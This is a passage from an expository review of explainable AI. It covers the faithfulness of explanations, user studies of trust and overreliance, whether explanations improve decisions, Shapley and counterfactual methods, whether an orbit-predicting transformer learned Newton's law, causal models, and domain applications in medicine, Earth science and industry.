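The patch model at the first hospital flagged 100 patients, of whom 90 had pneumonia. The faithful explanation for each of these predictions is that the X-ray showed a cloudy patch. This explanation would pass a deletion test, because removing the patch would reverse the prediction. But it is the same for the 90 correct predictions and the 10 false alarms, so it cannot help a doctor tell them apart. A doctor who accepts all the predictions will be right for 90 of the 100 patients, with or without the explanation.

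The scanner model at the second hospital also flagged 100 patients, but only 50 had pneumonia. Suppose its software showed a heat map outlining the lungs, much as an edge detector would. Doctors might find the map convincing and accept all 50 false alarms. The map could do well in a survey about trust, although it would fail the randomisation test. The faithful explanation, that staff had used a portable scanner, would give the doctors good reason to reject the model.

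### What user studies measure

Few papers on explainable AI test explanations with people, and those that do often measure opinions rather than decisions. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (Kim, Maathuis and Sent, 2024) reviewed 73 papers containing 77 user studies.

| What the study measured | Studies (of 77) |
|---|---|
| Trust in the AI system | 46 |
| Understanding of the AI system | 31 |
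| Satisfaction with the explanation | 22 |
| Performance on the task | 20 |

The search required abstracts to contain a word such as "trust" or "understandable", which probably inflated the first two figures. The review also left out explanations of images. Still, the emphasis on trust is a problem because, as Kim and colleagues note, people can find an explanation trustworthy even if it misrepresents the model.

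Trust can also lead to overreliance, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes as accepting incorrect AI output or leaving a decision to an AI system when that is inappropriate. A study can detect overreliance only if it includes cases where the AI is wrong.

In 33 of the 77 studies, the participants were not the system's intended users. Studies with expert users were more realistic but had only 24 participants on average. Only 19 of the 73 papers used an evaluation framework that also appeared in another paper, so results are hard to combine across papers.

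### The Utrecht loan experiment

*The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (Chae, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of overreliance and different styles of explanation. The 179 participants were students, doctoral researchers and people recruited online. Each judged four loan applications with the help of AI predictions, two of which were right and two wrong. They made a decision, saw an explanation and decided again.

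The researchers randomly divided the participants into six groups. Three groups read that the model was 96% accurate, and the other three read that it was 63% accurate. All six saw predictions from the same model, which was actually 85% accurate. In each set of three, one group saw LIME scores, one saw an if–then rule, and one saw counterfactuals, which describe changes to the application that would reverse the prediction.

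| Stated accuracy | Explanation | Correct decisions, before → after | Agreement with the AI, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | LIME scores | 2.14 → 2.21 | 3.17 → 2.90 |
| 96% | Rule | 2.27 → 2.23 | 3.13 → 3.30 |
| 96% | Counterfactual | 1.70 → 1.85 | 3.59 → 3.41 |
| 63% | LIME scores | 2.13 → 2.45 | 3.42 → 3.16 |
| 63% | Rule | 2.39 → 2.52 | 3.29 → 3.23 |
| 63% | Counterfactual | 2.39 → 2.84 | 3.16 → 3.48 |

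On average, participants agreed with the AI more than three times out of four, although it was right only twice, so they relied on it too much. Counterfactuals were the only explanation style that significantly increased the number of correct decisions, by an average of 0.31 out of four across both accuracy levels. LIME scores significantly reduced agreement, by an average of 0.27 out of four. Participants were most satisfied with the rules, which did not significantly improve their decisions.

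The counterfactual result is doubtful because the figures in the last row do not fit the design. With two right and two wrong predictions, someone who agrees with all four makes exactly two correct decisions, and someone who agrees with three makes at most three. An average agreement of 3.48 therefore allows an average of at most 2.52 correct decisions, not 2.84. Either one of these figures or the description of the experiment must be wrong. No group went without explanations, so some of the improvement may come from having a second chance to decide.

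Before seeing any explanation, people who read that the model was 63% accurate made an average of 0.26 more correct decisions than the others. Chae and colleagues suggest that reading a high accuracy figure made people less critical. But one of the three groups who read that the model was 96% accurate did much worse than the other two, although all three had been treated identically up to that point. Without the two counterfactual groups, the 0.26 difference shrinks to about 0.05.

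### Do explanations improve decisions?

In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined 33 studies of decisions that were either right or wrong. People who received predictions with explanations outperformed people who had no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but outperformed people who received predictions alone by only 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If accuracy on a task has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, 0.09 standard deviations is a gain of about 1.4 points.

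The estimated benefit over predictions alone was smallest in the most reliable studies.

| Risk of bias in the study | Benefit of adding explanations (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05, not statistically significant |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

Most of the improvement over unaided decisions therefore comes from the predictions, and the explanations may add nothing on average. The type of explanation made no significant difference. The analysis did not measure faithfulness, so it cannot show whether faithful explanations work better than unfaithful ones.

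A small average effect can also hide large differences between people. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added, but only 34 improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, people diagnosing genetic conditions from facial photographs found the AI support useful, but it had little effect on their performance.

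*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* appears more positive, since 23 of the 34 studies that measured decisions reported better diagnosis. But the review counts positive results without combining their effect sizes. At least one of its examples, a rise from 82.5% to 88.5% in neurosurgical diagnosis, seems to include the benefit of the AI's predictions as well as that of the explanations.

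Explanations can also increase reliance without improving judgment. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports that explanations often increase clinicians' trust and can make them more likely to accept wrong advice, but other studies in the review found that explanations made clinicians more suspicious of wrong recommendations.

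Written explanations may be particularly persuasive. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier research showing that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking their facts or logic. They may believe an explanation even when it contains an obvious mistake. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes research in which the AI gave a correct answer with a flawed explanation, and most people tried to reconcile the two instead of doubting the answer.

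People may use explanations better if they learn afterwards whether the AI was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies that compared people working with AI to the better of the two working alone. When people got explanations but no feedback on the right answers, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. When they got both, it did better by 0.30, but the plausible range ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

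People can perform worse than an accurate AI by rejecting its correct predictions, whether or not they see explanations, so the negative result does not mean that explanations made decisions worse. The evidence for feedback is also limited, since only ten of the 74 studies gave participants feedback, and none compared otherwise identical groups with and without it. Berger and colleagues therefore call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

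## Does explaining a model explain the real-world process it predicts?

A faithful explanation shows how a model gets from its inputs to its prediction, but it does not by itself explain the real-world process, because the model may rely on variables that accompany the outcome without causing it. Finding out what causes the outcome takes experiments or assumptions about causes that go beyond the data.

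### Two uses of a statistical model

*To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) distinguishes explanatory modelling, which tests a theory about causes, from predictive modelling, which aims at accurate outputs for new cases. An association is enough for prediction. For example, a falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, but moving its needle by hand does not cause one.

The two aims can even conflict. If we measure error by squaring it, the expected error on a new case is

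expected error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the variation that no model can predict. Bias comes from using the wrong form of equation, and variance comes from estimating the equation's numbers from a limited sample. Suppose the noise is 1.0. An equation that includes every cause might have no bias but a variance of 0.4, for a total error of 1.4. A shorter equation that leaves out a weak cause might have a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.1, for a total error of 1.2. The shorter equation predicts better, although it is wrong about the causes.

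Shmueli nevertheless wants scientists to use prediction more. Predictive models can suggest causes that nobody had thought of, and they provide a benchmark for theories. A theory that predicts much worse than the best predictive model probably leaves a lot unexplained.

### Two variables that always agree

Suppose a model predicts lung disease from two variables. The variable x1 is 1 if a person has stained fingers, and x2 is 1 if the person smokes. In the training records, all smokers have stained fingers and nobody else does, so x2 always equals x1. Each variable is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The model outputs x1.

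For a person with both, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide between the variables. How Shapley values divide it depends on how the software fills in variables it treats as unknown. Interventional Shapley values fill them in without regard to the known variables, while conditional Shapley values fill them in based on the known variables.

| Known variables | Expected output, interventional | Expected output, conditional |
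|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stained fingers only | 1 | 1 |
| Smoking only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The methods differ only when smoking is the one known variable. Under the conditional method, a smoker must have stained fingers, so the expected output rises to 1. Averaging over the two orders in which the variables can become known gives interventional values of 0.5 for stained fingers and 0 for smoking. The conditional values are 0.25 each, because whichever variable becomes known first raises the expected output by 0.5 and the other adds nothing.

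The interventional values correctly show that the model uses only the fingers, but anyone who took them as an explanation of the disease would conclude that smoking is harmless. The conditional values show that both variables carry the same information, but they would be identical if the model output x2 instead. No method could identify the cause from these records alone, because the two variables never differ. To find it, one would have to see whether people get ill less often after they stop smoking or after they clean their fingers.

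### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right method depends on the purpose. Interventional values are true to the model because they give credit only to variables that the model uses. However, calculating them requires running the model on cases that may be impossible, such as a non-smoker with stained fingers. Conditional values are true to the data because they reflect its correlations, but they can give credit to variables that the model ignores.

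Chen and colleagues demonstrated this with a linear model that predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using data on 25,535 people. Body-mass index was not an input, so its interventional value was 0. Its conditional value was not 0, because body-mass index is correlated with the inputs. Conditional values could therefore help someone check whether a model depends indirectly on a sensitive variable that its developers left out.

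Explanations that were true to the model worked better for finding changes that would lower a loan applicant's predicted risk of default. Researchers trained a model to predict who would default, then ranked each applicant's variables by both kinds of Shapley value. They replaced up to ten variables with their average values, starting with the highest-ranked. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much more, because the other ranking can give credit to variables that the model ignores, and changing those has no effect on its output.

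Being true to the data worked better in a search for important genes. The team took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Their model tended to use only one gene from a correlated group, so it could miss a gene that mattered. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 because it also assigned importance to genes the model hadn't used. But it would also assign importance to correlated genes with no effect on the response, so biologists would get a better list of candidates but would still need to test which ones were causes.

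The choice is still disputed, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates both versions.

### Counterfactual explanations

Counterfactual explanations, such as "had your income been higher, we would have granted the loan", usually give the smallest change to the input that would reverse the model's decision. Suppose a lender approves applicants with at least 10 points, calculated as

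points = 2 × (income in units of €10,000) + 3 × (1 for a savings account, otherwise 0)

An applicant who earns €35,000 and has no savings account gets 7 points. Two simple counterfactuals are true of the model. Its output would change if the applicant earned €50,000, and it would also change if the applicant had a savings account.

Explanations that are true of the lender's model may not be true of the applicant's ability to repay. In the lender's records, people with savings accounts may have repaid more often because they were careful with money. Opening an account would get this applicant the loan without making them more careful, so the predicted risk would fall while the real risk stayed the same. If many applicants did this, having an account would stop predicting repayment.

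A higher income might really make repayment easier, but the steps needed to get it could also change other things. For example, someone who moves to a better-paid job becomes a new employee, who may be easier to dismiss.

The loan experiment by Chen and colleagues has the same limitation. They changed numbers in a table and measured the model's response, not whether anyone repaid. The asthma rule is more dangerous, because a correct counterfactual could be that a pneumonia patient's predicted risk would have been lower with asthma. People can use counterfactuals to get a different decision from a model, but advice on changing the real outcome requires knowledge of its causes.

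### What a network learned from planetary orbits

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which made it possible to predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to falling objects and tides:

F = G × m₁m₂/r²

The force F depends on the two masses m₁ and m₂, the distance r between them and a constant G.

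In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that predicts orbits has learned this law. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next position.

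The network predicted orbits in new solar systems very well. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from simply repeating the planet's last position. At 100 steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

To find out what the network had learned, the team gave it further training on new tasks. Someone who knows Newton's law needs only a few examples to work out other quantities that depend on it, and a network that had learned the law should have the same advantage. There were three main tests:

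1. The team created 100 small datasets in which the right answer was a simple function of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. After training on each one, the network often gave similar answers for very different situations and different answers for similar ones.
2. They trained it to predict the gravitational force on planets in our solar system, using 1% of the true values. Its predictions for the rest were poor.
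3. They trained it to predict the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by its predictions.

The third test gave a different formula for each of five samples. The table shows three of the formulas, where m₁ is the planet's mass and m₂ is the star's.

| Source of the force predictions | Formula found (up to a constant factor) |
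|---|---|
| Network, sample 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Network, sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Network, sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Simple method given the true masses and distances, all five samples | m₁m₂/r² |

Two of the network's three formulas do not contain the distance. The last row shows that symbolic regression could have found the right law, but the comparison is uneven because the network had to infer masses and distances from the orbits. A planet's mass can hardly be inferred from its orbit around a much heavier star. The team reduced this problem by including two known forces from each test system in the further training. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, but its predictions implied another wrong law, m₁/eʳ.

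Networks trained on sequences of moves from the board game Othello seem to have learned little more about the board than they needed to predict the next move. They nearly always chose legal moves. When they were trained further to reconstruct the board, they often misplaced pieces, but the boards they produced still allowed the same next moves.

The team also tested three language models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, on five solar systems. For each system, the models received the planet's positions and ten of 450 force values, and most of their predictions for the other values were poor. The test was small, and the team did not tell the models that the numbers were forces. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa says the study tested whether AI had so far made the leap from prediction to understanding, not whether it could.

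### Did the test damage what it measured?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the further training destroyed knowledge the network already had. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the network unchanged and trained a linear probe to read the force from its activations. On 50 test sets outside the range of the training data, the probe's readings correlated with the true force at 0.91. After full further training, the network's own force predictions correlated with it at only 0.05.

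They attribute much of the damage to narrow data, because every star in their further training had the same mass. That could explain the result on our solar system, which has only one star, but not the failure on 9,000 systems, which Vafa and colleagues describe as having stars of many different masses.

Recovering information with a probe does not prove that the network used it. When the time steps are short, an accurate prediction of the next position almost determines the planet's acceleration, and therefore the force per unit of mass, however the network made the prediction. The formula that Internò and colleagues extracted from the probe contained a 1/r² term but also a leftover term, and they call the formula an approximation.

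Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and given each bin a random code, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues found that the released network had learned this only roughly. The best linear readout of a bin's position had an R² of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Without accurate positions, a network cannot work out the distances it needs to calculate forces.

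They then trained new networks on simpler orbits, using ordinary coordinates, and varied how many recent positions each network could use.

| Positions available | Readout of the force (R²) | Readout of the ellipse's shape (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Two positions are enough for Newton's method, because over a short time step

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

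and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is now. With 100 positions, a network can instead fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler did. The networks with more positions also predicted more accurately, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. As with Shmueli's two kinds of modelling, the better predictor was further from the mechanism. But every orbit in this experiment had a star of the same mass, so it did not test whether a network can learn how gravity depends on mass.

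Liu, in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, says that many different models can make equally good predictions on a single narrow task. More varied training might help a model learn Newton's laws, since fitting ellipses fails when the motion is chaotic.

These objections make it doubtful that the original network contained no information about forces, but they don't show that it had learned Newton's law. If Liu and colleagues are right that such networks tend to fit ellipses, even a complete and faithful explanation of one would describe ellipses rather than gravity.

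### Evidence from other networks

Systems can also get good results with a poor model of the world without further training. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied systems that learn to control simple objects, such as a pole balanced on a cart. Each system predicts how its internal state will change after an action. The researchers compared these predictions with the state the system reached after observing what happened. Systems that learned from images could score well on their task even though their predictions were inaccurate.

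In one design, the researchers then removed the parts trained to estimate rewards and choose actions, so the system had to plan using its predictions alone. When the system learned from images, its scores fell sharply on two of the three tasks. The removed parts had been compensating for a poor model of how the objects move.

*Physics Steering* (2025) examines Walrus, a large network trained on simulations of many physical systems. The researchers subtracted the network's activations for one physical regime from those for a contrasting regime, then used the difference to steer its predictions. The predictions changed in interpretable ways, even for unrelated physical systems. This shows that the network uses this difference in activations when it makes predictions, but not that it follows the correct equations.

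### Building physical laws into a model

Researchers who want a model to reflect the real-world process can build known laws into it. Training a physics-informed neural network minimises

(error on the data) + λ × (violation of a known equation)

where λ sets the importance of the equation. A cooling cup of coffee, for example, roughly follows dT/dt = −k(T − room temperature), where T is its temperature and k is its rate of cooling. The penalty is the square of the difference between the two sides. With only a few measurements, many curves fit the data, and the penalty favours those that a real cup could follow. Training can also estimate k. But the equation is an assumption, so if it is wrong, the penalty pulls the predictions towards the wrong answer.

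The structure of a network can also reflect physics. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019) describes networks that calculate a "message" between each pair of objects and combine the messages each object receives. This matches how forces add up in mechanics, so researchers can examine the part that calculates messages on its own as a candidate force law.

*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022) applied this approach to 30 years of data on the Sun, planets and large moons. After training the network, the researchers used symbolic regression on the part that represented the force. This produced a formula equivalent to Newton's law of gravity, and the method also estimated the masses. Vafa and colleagues point out that the network's design already included Newton's laws of motion. The method therefore found the formula for gravity, not the idea that forces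 cause acceleration, so the result is less opposed to the orbit study than it appears.

### What symbolic regression can get wrong

Symbolic regression builds formulas from a list of operations, such as addition and multiplication, and looks for one that balances accuracy and simplicity. If the forces at distances r = 1, 2 and 3 are 36, 9 and 4, the formula 36/r² fits exactly, while 36/r gives 36, 18 and 12. A longer formula could also fit all three points, so the search favours short ones.

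A formula fitted to a network's outputs or activations can only be as good as the network. Internò and colleagues tried to recover the relation between energy E and pressure P from networks trained on simulated gases. For a turbulent layer of gas, which the best network predicted fairly well, they got E ≈ 1.48P, close to the true 1.5P. For an exploding star, which all the networks predicted poorly, they got a formula with no physical meaning.

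A law that fits the data closely can also contain an invented mechanism. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) tested whether 14 language models could find laws in scientific data. On a task about how gold captures neutrons, Qwen3.7-Max produced the best-fitting law and beat the strongest published baseline. But its law included a second peak in the capture rate, at about 47 electronvolts, that was not in the data. The law scored zero for validity on the benchmark.

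### Causal models

A causal model states which variables affect which others, often as a diagram with arrows. Researchers can use it to estimate what would happen if they changed one variable and left the rest of the process alone. If a variable Z affects both X and the outcome Y, and nothing else does, the estimate is

P(Y if we set X) = Σ P(Y given X and Z) × P(Z)

with the sum taken over all values of Z.

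Suppose a hospital has 100 severely ill patients, of whom 30% die, and 100 mildly ill patients, of whom 10% die. Staff use a portable scanner for 80 of the severely ill and 20 of the mildly ill, and the scanner has no effect on survival.

| Scanner | Severely ill | Mildly ill | Expected deaths among 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable | 80 | 20 | 24 + 2 = 26 |
| Fixed | 20 | 80 | 6 + 8 = 14 |

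A model without data on how ill the patients were would correctly predict more deaths after a portable scan, and a faithful explanation of the model would highlight the scanner. But the causal formula, which averages over how ill patients are, gives a death rate of 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% = 20% for either scanner, so changing the scanner would not prevent any deaths.

The calculation works only if the diagram is right and the hospital has recorded how ill each patient was. If staff also chose the scanner for some unrecorded reason that affects survival, the estimate could be wrong, and no one could detect the error from the table. Shmueli lists causal diagrams and designed experiments among the proper methods for testing causes, but notes that social scientists usually fit ordinary association-based models and rely on theory to justify the causal claim.

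### From an explanation to an experiment

An explanation can still suggest what to test. Bajorath (2026) writes in *Commentary on the fundamentals and development of artificial intelligence models* that a model's explanation is causal only if the inputs it highlights are directly responsible for the natural outcome, and that checking this typically requires an experiment. For example, if a model predicts that a molecule blocks an enzyme and the explanation highlights one chemical group, chemists could replace that group and measure the effect. If the new molecule blocked the enzyme just as well, the group might not be responsible for the blocking, even if the model relied on it for the prediction.

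Bajorath thinks AI models still have limited influence on laboratory work, partly because experimenters have little reason to plan their research around predictions they cannot understand. Explanations could help them choose which predictions to test.

In 2026, Liu and colleagues used an explanation to form a hypothesis and then tested it by experiment, though on networks instead of nature. Inspecting the orbit network suggested that blurred positions had kept it from learning Newton's law. To test this, they trained networks with exact coordinates, but these still fitted ellipses. The blurring was a real fault, but the force could be read precisely only when they also limited the network to two positions.

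*Model Discovery Agent* (2026) uses a language model to help find an explicit model of the mechanism and design experiments as part of that search. The researchers judge the explicit model by its forecasts for unseen experimental conditions. This is a harder test than accuracy on more data of the same kind, because a wrong mechanism that fits the old data may fail when the conditions change.

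## How have medicine, Earth science, industry and lending built explanations for their own needs?

Researchers in these fields have mostly adapted existing methods to their own data and users, and lenders also have to meet legal requirements. Some teams have tested their explanations with intended users, but these trials measured users' opinions or how far they followed the AI, so they do not show that the explanations led to better decisions.

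### Explaining a patient's predicted diagnoses

Doctor AI is a neural network that uses a patient's past hospital visits to predict the diagnoses at the next one. In *Co-design of Human-centered, Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support*, Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2023) built an explainer for it called Doctor XAI. The team of data scientists, designers and specialists in how people use computers considered the explainer too technical for clinicians to help build, but asked clinicians to test the first prototype.

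The data came from 43,697 patients of a Boston hospital, each admitted at least twice. Each visit is a list of codes from ICD-9, a standard classification of diseases. For new patients, Doctor AI's top 30 predictions, out of 273 categories, included 70% of the diagnoses that doctors recorded at the next visit.

ICD-9 is a simple medical ontology, a map of how medical concepts relate to one another. Its codes form a tree. For example, 276.1 (overly dilute blood) and 276.2 (overly acidic blood) both belong to category 276, disorders of fluid and acid balance. Software that ignores the tree treats a broken hand as no more similar to a broken wrist than to food poisoning. Doctor XAI instead calculates the similarity of two codes a and b as

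2 × d(L, root) / [d(a, L) + d(b, L) + 2 × d(L, root)]

L is the most specific category that contains both codes, and d is the number of steps between two points in the tree. Codes 276.1 and 276.2 are both in category 276, which is three steps below the root, so their similarity is 6/(1 + 1 + 6) = 0.75. A fluid disorder and a disease of the oesophagus share only the root, so their similarity is 0.

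To explain a prediction, Doctor XAI takes these steps:

1. Find the real patients whose histories are most similar to this patient's. Ten worked best.
2. Make altered copies of their histories by picking a code at random and removing every code in the same category.
3. Run Doctor AI on the copies.
4. Turn each history into one number per diagnosis, adding 0.5 if it occurred at the last visit, 0.25 if it occurred at the visit before, and so on.
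5. Train a decision tree to reproduce Doctor AI's predictions, and present the branch that applies to this patient as a rule.

This method resembles LIME but uses a decision tree instead of a linear equation. The ontology makes the altered histories more realistic and reduces their number. One example patient has seven different codes, which the software could remove in 128 combinations. The codes belong to three categories, so removing them by category leaves only eight combinations.

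Panigutti and colleagues tested the explainer on 1,000 patients with heart conditions. The table shows how well the trees reproduced Doctor AI's predictions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Trained on real patients only | Trained on altered copies |
|---|---|---|
| Without the ontology | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| With the ontology | 0.83 | 0.90 |

Both the ontology and the altered copies helped. But each version seems to have been tested on altered patients generated in its own way, so some of the ontology's advantage may come from easier test cases. The score also measures only whether the tree and the network give the same answers, which they could do for different reasons, as Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations implies.

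The explanations lose some more accuracy when the software puts the tree's rules into words. In one example, the tree predicts a heart attack if the value for a past coronary angioplasty (a procedure to widen a heart artery) is above 0.3125 and two other conditions are met. The software rounds the threshold down to 0.25 and writes that the angioplasty "was diagnosed at least once in the last two visits". A patient with the code only at the second-to-last visit has a value of 0.25, which fits the sentence but not the rule. The scores in the table are for the trees, so they don't account for this loss in the sentences that clinicians read.

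### What changed after clinicians tried it

For the user test, the team recruited healthcare workers online and analysed the answers of 41, including 26 nurses and 11 doctors. Each participant estimated two patients' chances of a heart attack, saw Doctor AI's prediction and estimated again. For one patient, the prediction came with an explanation. The team measured how far people moved towards the AI:

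weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |AI's estimate − first estimate|

The team counted the AI's estimate as 100%, so someone who went from 40% to 60% had a weight of advice of 20/60, or 0.33. The median was 0.33 with explanations and 0.12 without, a statistically significant difference. Explanations did not significantly change people's confidence in their estimates, their stated trust or their intention to use the system.

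Panigutti and colleagues chose only patients for whom Doctor AI's prediction was correct, so moving towards it was always an improvement. The test can't show whether explanations would make people follow wrong predictions too. The team sees a risk of this, because people followed the explained predictions more even though many found the explanations frustrating.

Almost all participants preferred the version with explanations, but many complained that it contained too much information and that the ICD-9 codes were confusing. One wrote, "It is not an explanation, it just highlights the higher risk codes". Others asked how reliable the predictions were. Many comments on both versions expressed a fear that AI would replace human judgment.

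In response, the team redesigned the interface to reveal information in stages. Clinicians first see each patient's name and risk. They can then ask for basic details, an explanation in words, a timeline of the relevant diagnoses and finally the full history. The codes appear only when they hover over a diagnosis.

The new version still gives no information about reliability, because Doctor AI does not provide any. Some participants had also wanted to see the time between visits, which this version of Doctor AI does not use. Displaying it might help clinicians make their own estimates, but would not help explain the prediction. Ten members of the team compared the two designs and found the new one easier to use. Clinicians did not test it, so its benefit is still a hypothesis.

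### Asking lung specialists what they need

*Clearing the Air* (Oltmans, 2023), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, started from doctors' needs instead of an existing explanation method. The thesis concerns idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a chronic scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Oltmans observed consultations and grouped posts from an online patient forum by topic to map what patients go through. Medical staff at the Erasmus MC hospital in Rotterdam then checked the map in a design session with computer scientists and designers.

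Lung specialists knew little about explanation methods, so Oltmans did not ask them to choose between LIME and SHAP. Instead, the researchers built a prototype to get them thinking about explanations. It sorted messages from invented patients by topic and mood and showed the words that had led to each classification. In later interviews, medical staff also discussed six mock-ups of different visual explanations.

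Oltmans concluded that explanations should suit the task, offer the right amount of detail and fit into the hospital's routine. Doctors also wanted AI to act as a colleague and to mimic human judgment. But if the model does not reason like a doctor, an explanation that mimics human judgment is not faithful to the model. The study involved few people and one disease, and it did not test whether any explanation improved a diagnosis.

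### Recommendations for Earth science

In Earth science, users want to know why a model considers a slope likely to collapse, or which climate variables matter most in predicting a drought. Jesper Dramsch, a machine learning expert at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and collaborators from several disciplines reviewed such uses in *Nature Geoscience* in 2025. They drew on published research, case studies and focus groups. ECMWF's *Unlocking the black box* summarises their four recommendations:

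- Consider explanation methods when funding projects, reviewing papers and putting AI into use.
- Examine AI tools and datasets for their limits before applying them.
- Encourage Earth scientists and AI experts to work together.
- Build explanation into existing workflows.

The recommendations respond to practical obstacles. Many Earth scientists saw the value of explanations but lacked the time and resources to produce them. In natural hazards work and surveying, explanation became a priority only when paying users or funders required it. Dramsch and colleagues also found problems with the accuracy and reliability of current methods, so using them more widely would not be enough. The recommendations propose changes to how the field works, but the summary reports no test of whether they improve forecasts or decisions.

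The summary mentions concept relevance propagation as a way to link predictions to ideas that people understand. It starts with a network's output score and passes it backwards, dividing it among the units in each layer in proportion to their contributions. It can then follow only the share that passed through one internal feature. Suppose a network gives a hillside a landslide score of 0.9, of which 0.6 passes through a feature for steep slopes and 0.3 through one for bare soil. An ordinary heat map would combine the two, but concept relevance propagation can show separately where on the hillside each mattered.

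This describes more of the model's computation than LIME or SHAP does. But as with other internal features, people have to choose the names, and researchers have to intervene on a feature to confirm that it affects the prediction as the map suggests.

### How ECMWF checks its forecasts

ECMWF runs AIFS, a machine learning system trained on weather data going back to 1979. ECMWF sees explanation methods as an addition to its established forecast checks, some of which already reveal a lot about how AI models behave.

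One check measures forecast activity, or how much a forecast varies, because a forecast can have a good error score and still be too smooth. Suppose a storm will lower the air pressure by 20 units at one of two places, with equal chances. A forecast that picks one place has no error half the time. The other half, it is wrong by 20 units at both places, and its squared error is 400 + 400 = 800. Its average squared error is therefore 400. A forecast of a 10-unit drop at both places always has a squared error of 100 + 100 = 200. This smoother forecast scores better, although it never predicts a storm of the right strength.

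Something similar probably happened with tropical cyclone Freddy. Two early AI models, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet, predicted its location well but underestimated its peak intensity. ECMWF explains this error by how such models are trained. Meteorologists found the flaw by looking at the forecast of a real storm, without tracing the models' internal steps.

ECMWF also tests what happens when certain observations are missing, as they would be if a satellite failed. Forecasts often remained good in these tests. This is useful for planning, but it doesn't show that the model doesn't use those observations when they are available, since other observations may contain the same information.

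Dramsch acknowledges that AI weather models rely on correlations and have not explicitly learned physics. He wants a trusted organisation to review a prediction before anyone acts on it. For AIFS, ECMWF reports results from forecast checks, but the use of explanation methods is still mostly planned.

### Explanations for plant operators

In the process industries, which include oil refining, papermaking and food production, "process" means continuous production. Between 2022 and 2025, the EXPLAIN project brought together 15 partners from Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to develop explanations for eight industrial use cases, including power generation, mining, pulp production, vibration monitoring and electronics inspection. AI developers worked with plant operators, engineers and design researchers, and concentrated on post-hoc methods.

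EXPLAIN Project's *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook based on this work, describes three dashboards in detail.

| Task | Developer and partner | Explanations | Users' reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting flotation, which separates minerals from ore | ABB and Boliden | Similar past situations, sensor trends, an uncertainty band, a choice of models | Preferred sensor trends to the list of models. Some did not understand the uncertainty band |
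| Finding faults in a power plant | ABB and LEAG | Sensors that contributed most, similar past faults, how the signal should have looked, related alarms | Found the sensor ranking most helpful, because it showed where to look for the fault |
| Inspecting electronics | Prodrive and Marantz-Electronics | A heat map of the defect and an image of a good component | Liked having both, and wanted more interaction |

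The guidebook reports these reactions without numbers. The reactions show which displays people liked, but not whether operators found faults faster or made fewer mistakes. The developers added written explanations to the power-plant dashboard after the evaluation, so the explanations' expected benefit is untested.

Operators wanted to know about causes. Suppose a blocked valve lowers both the temperature and the quality of the product, and the model predicts low quality from the temperature. An attribution would correctly highlight the temperature, but heating the material would not clear the valve. EXPLAIN Project found that explanations were hard to use when correlations differed from operators' causal thinking in this way. In pulp production, the effect of a change can take several hours to appear, which makes causes even harder to identify.

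An explanation can also compare the current case with a past one. If today's vibration resembles one from last March, the operator may find in the logbook what was wrong then and how staff fixed it. This gives the operator independent evidence about the machine and may be more useful than an attribution, but it reveals little about the model's computation.

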